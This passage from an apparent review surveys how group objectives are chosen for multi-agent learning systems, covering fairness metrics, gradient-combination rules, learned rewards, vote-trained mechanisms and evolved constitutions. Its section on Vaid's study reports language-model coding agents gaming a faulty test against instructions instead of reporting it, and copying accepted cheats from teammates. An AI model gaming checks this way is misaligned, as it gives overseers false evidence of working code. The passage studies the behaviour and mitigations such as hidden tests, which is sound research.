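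$$c \ge \frac{\log 6 - \log 4}{\log 4 - \log 1} \approx 0.29.$$

The advantage depends on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Adding ten points to every reward changes the logarithmic condition to $c \ge 0.55$ but leaves the other threshold at 0.67.

### Selecting learners by harvest or by Nash welfare

Designers also choose an objective when they pick the best of several trained systems. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The study trained agents that care about others without seeing the others' rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to judge how well the others are doing. A comparison group saw the others' true rewards.

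The researchers tested 108 candidate settings with five agents in Clean Up, using three runs per setting. They selected one setting by total harvest and one by Nash welfare, then retrained both from scratch in eight new runs. They calculated Nash welfare by adding 1 to each agent's return, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting 1. If four agents got 350 apples each and the fifth got none, Nash welfare would be about 108. Sharing the same 1,400 apples equally would raise it to 280.

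| Selected by | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

The harvests differ by less than 4%, well within the uncertainty between runs, but the poorest agent gets about fifty times as many apples under the second choice. Agents in the first group saw one another's true rewards and gave them a fixed weight, while agents in the second disliked inequality and used their own estimates of those rewards. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of changing the objective.

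Fairness seems to reduce the harvest more when the comparison is with benevolent agents, which see the others' true rewards and try to raise the average. The benevolent agents harvested more, but left at least one agent with nothing.

| Number of agents | Benevolent agents: apples, poorest | Selected by Nash welfare: apples, poorest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,010, 0 | 768, 173 |
| 5 | 1,530, 0 | 1,353, 252 |
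| 7 | 2,609, 0 | 1,953, 34 |

In this comparison, the fairer systems harvested 12% to 25% less. However, choosing by Nash welfare isn't always reliable. For one type of learner, the setting with the higher Nash welfare in the selection runs later harvested more apples than the setting chosen by harvest (1,710 against 1,405) but left its poorest agent with none. Three runs per setting were too few to identify the fairer setting.

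In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only near other apples, Nash welfare often favoured equal but low production. Under five of the settings it selected, the seven agents harvested 209 to 214 apples in total, about the same as selfish learners. The most productive group harvested 744, but its poorest agent got about 3.

In another productive group, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, leaving the other six with an average of 16. Agents averaged 30 under selfish learning, so most were better off in the less productive group, and Nash welfare reflects that. This means the lower output isn't clearly a case of levelling down. Disappointingly, though, the selected settings didn't combine equality with a healthy orchard. The highest Nash welfare in this game, 42, came from a control group whose agents ignored each other's rewards, so a high score doesn't prove that agents have learned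 to care about one another.

A fair division can also lower the group's total only because agents fail to coordinate. In Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever and lose 1 point each so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The group's best total is 17, but the same three agents usually pull the lever every time. Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a record of past episodes and reduced the reward of those that had been ahead. The lowest average return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the total fell to about 13.

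Perfect turn-taking would give every agent 3.4 points and keep the total at 17. But these agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, as if independently, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time. Giving the agents better information about who had pulled the lever in the past didn't recover the lost points.

### Combining individual and collective gradients

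Some researchers keep the individual and collective objectives separate and combine their gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to an agent's policy increases an objective fastest. The two gradients conflict when they are more than 90 degrees apart, because following one then makes the other objective worse.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, proposed altruistic gradient adjustment, or AgA. Let $\xi$ contain the gradient of each agent's own loss with respect to its own policy, and let $\xi_c$ contain the corresponding gradients of the collective loss. The agents move against

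$$\tilde\xi = \xi_c + \kappa\left(\xi + H_c^{\top}\xi_c\right),$$

where $H_c$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. The last term depends on how the collective gradient changes nearby. The algorithm picks the sign of $\kappa$ so that, close to a point where the collective gradient is zero, the adjustment pulls the agents in if the point is stable and pushes them away if it isn't. This result concerns the collective objective and doesn't guarantee any agent a particular share.

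Li and colleagues tested the rule on two players who each have 1 point and can put any part of it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally. If both contribute everything, each ends up with 1.5. These are the averages over 50 runs of up to 100 steps:

| Training | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.133 | 1.184 | 2.316 |
| Total payoff | 1.433 | 1.381 | 2.814 |
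| AgA | 1.443 | 1.459 | 2.903 |

The lower of the two averages was 1.133 under selfish training, 1.381 under collective training and 1.443 with AgA. But the highest total in this game also gives both players the same payoff, so collective training didn't have to sacrifice either player's payoff. AgA did better because it came closer to the optimum in the available steps.

AgA also produced larger and more equal harvests over three runs in five-agent versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Its collective loss in these games included a term that rewards equality, so the gradient rule may not explain all of the improvement.

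Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, use a simpler rule called FCGrad. Each agent estimates its own expected return $V_{\text{ind}}$ and the group's average $V_{\text{col}}$, with gradients $g_{\text{ind}}$ and $g_{\text{col}}$, and updates its policy as follows:

1. If the gradients don't conflict, it follows the weighted sum $(1-\beta)g_{\text{ind}} + \beta g_{\text{col}}$.
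2. If they conflict and the agent is at or below the average, it follows its own gradient after removing the part that would harm the group:

$$g = g_{\text{ind}} - \frac{g_{\text{ind}} \cdot g_{\text{col}}}{\lVert g_{\text{col}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{col}}.$$

3. If they conflict and the agent is above the average, it follows the group's gradient after removing the part that would harm the agent itself.

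Suppose the gradient of an agent's own return is $g_{\text{ind}} = (1, 0)$ and the gradient of the group's average return is $g_{\text{col}} = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. An agent below the average moves along (0.5, 0.5), which raises its own return and leaves the group's average unchanged for a small step. An agent above the average moves along (0, 1), which raises the average and leaves its own return unchanged.

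Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step lowers neither the agent's own return nor the average. They conclude that all agents improve together, but the proof covers one agent's update at a time. If an agent's own return rises while the average stays the same, the others' combined return must fall by the same amount. So in a conflict, agents that are behind gain at the others' expense, and agents that are ahead give something to the others.

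In a second theorem, Kim and Sycara state that every agent's return converges to the average if conflicts keep recurring, though they admit that conflicts may not keep recurring in practice. The theorem also needs a condition that rules out gradients pointing in exactly opposite directions. For example, suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$, the agent's own return is $\theta$, and the group's average is $5 - \theta$. At $\theta = 0$ the gradients are 1 and −1, so the subtraction leaves zero and the agent's return stays at 0 while the average is 5.

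In tests with four runs per method, FCGrad gave the worst-off agent a higher return than any of the six alternatives did in all three games. The table shows the Gini index for some of the methods.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

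In Cleanup, FCGrad also achieved an average return comparable to that of agents trained only on the collective return. Much of the improvement in equality in Cleanup and Unfair Coins came from the weighted sum, which has the same effect as training each agent on a mixture of its own return and the average return. Handling conflicts separately improved equality further, but by a smaller amount.

In Unfair Coins, making the agents' returns equal can reduce their total return. The game has the same rewards as Coins, but fifteen of every sixteen coins are green on average. If the agents collect all sixteen coins and the red agent takes $k$ of the green ones, the red agent gets $1 + k$ points and the green agent gets $15 - 3k$.

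| Objective | Green coins taken by red | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Highest product | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Highest minimum | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

FCGrad brought the two agents to nearly identical returns, as the last row requires. Its $\beta$ sets the balance between individual and collective returns when the gradients agree, but the rule has no setting for how much total reward to give up for equality. A designer who prefers the second row needs a different rule.

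## Who sets the objective, and can it be learned from people's judgments?

In Unfair Coins, the sum, the product and the minimum each lead to a different division of the same sixteen coins, and the game doesn't determine which division is right. So far, the designer has chosen the objective by writing a formula. An objective can also come from people's comparisons of whole episodes, or from a collective choice by the people it affects.

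| Source of the objective | What people supply | What the designer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's formula | Nothing | The formula and its weights |
| Judgments on episodes | Which of two episodes went better | Who judges, and how to combine conflicting judgments |
| Collective choice | Votes between rules or systems | Who votes, on which options, and how to count the votes |

A formula is easy to apply and inspect, but it contains only what the designer thought of. Judgments are useful when people can recognise a good outcome more easily than they can define one. Voting also gives people a say in rules that affect them, though the designer still has influence, as the last column shows.

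### From ranked episodes to rewards

Multi-agent reward prediction (MARP), which Caftory and colleagues proposed in August 2026, turns rankings of whole episodes into a reward for each agent at each step. It repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, each acting on its own local view. A group metric, such as efficiency, scores the whole episode.
2. The algorithm compares pairs of stored episodes and labels the one with the higher score as better. It discards ties.
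3. A neural network shared by all agents learns to predict a reward $\hat r(o,a)$ from one agent's observation and action. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the total predicted rewards in episodes $x$ and $y$, the predicted probability that $x$ is better is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}.$$

   Training makes these probabilities fit the labels, and pairs with a large gap in the metric count for more.

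4. Each agent trains on the rewards that the network predicts for its own observations and actions.

Suppose the network's predicted rewards total 3 for one episode and 2 for another, so it predicts a 73% chance that the first is better. If the label marks the second as better, training lowers the predicted reward for whatever was more common in the first. Perhaps agents in the first episode picked apples that stood alone, which kept the patch from growing back. The network then learns to predict less reward for picking lone apples, without being given any information about how apples grow.

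In one variant, the network compares totals over all agents. In the other, it compares one agent's record from each episode and gives that record the label of the whole episode. The labels in the second variant are less reliable, because a careful agent in a greedy group gets the label of a bad episode.

Neither variant can represent equality exactly. If A and B pick five apples each in one episode, and A picks all ten in another, each variant predicts the same total for both episodes whenever the ten picks look alike up close. The network can only use local signs that tend to accompany equality.

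### What happened in Harvest

Caftory and colleagues tested MARP in Harvest. Agents that trained with PPO on their own apples stripped the orchard and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried. With efficiency as the metric, both variants of MARP avoided this collapse. The variant that used totals over all agents learned to give a lower reward for a lone apple than for one with four neighbours, while the other variant learned no clear difference.

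With efficiency alone as the metric, equality fell steadily in the variant that uses single agents' records. When the metric was efficiency times equality, both variants overharvested even more at first but ended with high equality. For every pair of metrics the researchers tried, adding the second metric improved results on that metric without reducing efficiency.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the learned reward. The PPO agents were trained on their own apples, while the MARP agents were trained on a group objective, so the comparison changed both the objective and the method. A better baseline would train PPO agents directly on the group's total. The learning algorithm also matters. DQN, an older method that learns from stored experience, eventually recovered from overharvesting with the plain reward, though it needed many more training steps.

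More importantly, a program rather than a person labelled every pair of episodes. It computed the metric and made no errors, so the objective was still a designer's formula. Human judgments would be noisier and less consistent. The experiments show, in one game with similar agents, that a network can translate a group metric into useful local rewards, but they don't test whether it can do the same for what people want.

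### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to divide the proceeds of a shared investment in a way that the investors would vote for.

In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it. One player always receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. If those three receive 2 each and contribute everything, while the rich player contributes 4, the fund grows from 10 coins to 16.

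| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin it contributes, so everyone is tempted to hold back. The second rule removes that temptation but preserves the initial inequality. The third helps the poorer players, but here the rich player loses about 2 coins by contributing. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

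The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people's play in earlier sessions. These simulated players tended to vote for the rule that had paid them more relative to the coins they received. The system then learned a rule that maximised simulated votes, and data from new players improved the simulation for the next cycle. The final rule was close to the third rule in the table, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

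New groups then played under both the learned rule and a rival rule before voting between them. Each rule's chance of being used for further paid rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
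| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The learned rule had a small lead over the third rival, and in the most unequal groups it got only 47.4% of the votes. The fourth rival shows why the researchers needed data from people. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players. Rich human players responded by contributing less, which left everyone worse off.

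Maximising votes ignores how much each player has at stake, because a vote records only which rule the player prefers. A rule that gives three players one more coin each and takes ten from the fourth can win by three votes to one. This weakness is less visible in this game because the rich player could protect itself by not contributing, but a household that depends on a shared power line may have no such option. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger to minorities and suggest building protections into the objective.

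The researchers also had to choose the rival rules used in training. *HCMD-zero* (2022) removes that choice by repeating the cycle of collecting data, modelling the players and improving the rule. It starts with a random rule and asks people to vote between two runs of the same rule, which differ only by chance (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, *Deep mechanism design*, 2025). After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a rule may try to influence that rule.

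### The most productive rule was not the favourite

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) chose the objective themselves in a later experiment, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. They trained a planner to maximise players' total earnings. In each round, the planner gave four players units from a shared pool, and they decided how much to keep. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200 units.

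The researchers studied the trained planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that imitates it. The rule mixes equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player last returned. With $R$ units in the pool, the weight on equal shares is $(R/200)^{22}$, which is 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. Until the pool is almost full, the rule therefore favours players who give back, and then it moves towards equal shares for everyone.

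A retrained version of the planner produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, but divided them less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the planner's goal. A designer who looked only at total earnings would still have picked the planner, which players liked less.

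### What remains to be chosen when groups disagree

A vote between two rules produces a winner directly. If a system instead learns a separate reward function for each group, as in the method of Zhong and colleagues, the designer still has to choose a welfare function to combine them, such as a sum, product or minimum. Their method also requires someone to choose the groups, set their weights and decide which preferences are acceptable.

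The designer's list of groups can change which plan is best. Suppose agent B in the orchard stands for two groups with identical interests, and the designer lists them separately. The sums for the four plans become 12, 13, 12 and 6, so P2 replaces P1 as the best plan, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Uneven data can have a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues optimise a pessimistic estimate of welfare to guard against estimation errors. Suppose two groups each have an estimated reward of 0.6, with margins of error of 0.05 and 0.3. Their pessimistic values are 0.55 and 0.3, so a designer who maximises the minimum would treat the second group as worse off only because it supplied less data.

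The method also assumes that people answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences in such systems.

### Objectives written in words

Designers often give groups of language models an objective as written instructions. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for "constitutions" that produce good group behaviour. A constitution here is a list of plain-language rules, ordered by priority.

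Six agents in two teams gather materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least, which gives agents a reason to sabotage one another. Each run receives the score

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the completed share of the projects, $V$ the share of agents that survive and $C$ the frequency of conflict. A language model rewrites the constitution, tests each version in two runs and builds on the best ones.

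| Constitution | Projects completed | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage others and hoard | 26% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 0% | 0.556 |

The top rule in the best constitution was to deposit needed materials immediately. Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest spent 62% of their actions on messages and other social behaviour, compared with 1% under the best constitution. Specific instructions worked better in this game. But the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 explained the game without giving the scoring formula, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a model can write rules for a known objective.

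The score measures less than its three terms suggest. The simulation always removes four of the six agents, so survival can't exceed one third. The survival term adds the same 0.1 to each of the last three rows, so they differ mostly in productivity. The researchers also count a run as a failure if all survivors belong to one team, but the formula has no term for this.

Kumar and colleagues checked 27 sets of weights and found that the constitution produced by the search always scored higher than "helpful, harmless and honest", which always scored higher than sabotage. Any positive weights would give the same order, because each scores at least as well as the next on all three terms. But the search could have produced different rules if it had used different weights.

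Agents can also write their own constitution. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares an evolutionary search with a process in which agents propose amendments and vote on them, both starting from a blank constitution. In the voting instructions, the designer asks each agent whether an amendment would improve the society's stability and cooperation, so the designer's objective still influences the vote.

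Another approach is to evaluate the models' choices without changing their instructions. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, gave 15 language models, all released in 2025 or earlier, 1,535 scenarios about matters such as military escalation. Each scenario is structured as a game with two players and two actions. The researchers scored outcomes by the sum of the payoffs, the lower of the two payoffs, and the product of the players' gains over their lowest possible payoffs.

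The three welfare functions gave the same best outcomes in 90% of scenarios. They differed only in some versions of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. For example, both might get 3 if both swerve and −10 if neither does, while a lone swerver gets 1 and the other driver 5.

| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
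| Both swerve | 6 | 3 | 13 × 13 = 169 |
| One swerves | 6 | 1 | 11 × 15 = 165 |
| Neither swerves | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The sum ranks the first two outcomes equally, while the other functions rank the first higher. Overall agreement is high because all the chosen games treat the two players symmetrically. In the orchard, where the agents can take on unequal roles, each of the same three functions ranks a different plan highest.

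The models made the best choice for the group, measured by the sum, 61% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered this share by about 11 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The wording of a task can therefore change group behaviour even when the underlying game and the objective stay the same.

### How cheating on a score spreads

Once agents can see how a designer measures success, they may find ways to raise the score without doing what the designer wants. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how this behaviour spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated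 if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents whose record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat.

When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Agents can learn from a cheat how to pass the test even if it is labelled as rejected, though labels do have some effect. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

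Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents and labelled no work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread, but more agents cheated if the warning came after the cheat had been labelled as accepted. In teams, 82% cheated after such a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat.

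Agents did not always copy a cheat they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The percentages may not carry over to other settings, because most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

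With any measured group objective, a few bad results have little effect on the average if agents make independent mistakes. But if agents copy one another, a single flaw in the measure can affect nearly every result, and adding more agents does not help. The group's score may even look perfect, because every agent passes the faulty test.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. The designer of a group objective can likewise hide a second measure from the agents. For example, a designer who measures peace by counting agents in time-out can also check a sample of episodes for shots that missed.

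Learned rewards add another source of error. If MARP agents exploit a mistake in the reward network, the metric gives the resulting episodes a low score, and later training can correct the network. But training reinforces behaviour that exploits a flaw in the metric itself, because those episodes get a high score.

### Can one number represent contested aims?

Caftory and colleagues accept that a fixed metric may be inadequate when aims are unclear, changing or contested. Voting can make the problem precise. Suppose three groups rank three plans for a river as follows:

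- Group 1 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- Group 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Group 3 prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Two groups out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No score can reproduce these majorities, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y a higher score than Z, and Z a higher score than X.

One reply is to use the comparisons directly. Zhong and colleagues use them to find a "von Neumann winner", a lottery over options that gets at least half the votes, on average, against any alternative. In this example, the lottery gives each plan a probability of one third. This avoids giving each plan a single score, but someone still has to decide how much each group's vote counts, and the lottery doesn't account for how strongly the groups feel.

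Defenders of explicit scores can also point out that every trained system makes trade-offs. If the designer doesn't specify how much total reward to give up for equality, the answer depends on details of the training method, as it does with FCGrad. People can at least inspect a written score and object to it. This is a good reason to state an objective, but it doesn't justify letting one team choose it or keeping it forever.

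Designers can instead treat the score as provisional. They could train several systems at different points on the trade-off frontier, let the people affected try them, and repeat the vote as conditions change. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that votes alone leave out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Revising the objective also takes computing time, because MARP needs a new reward network for each new metric.
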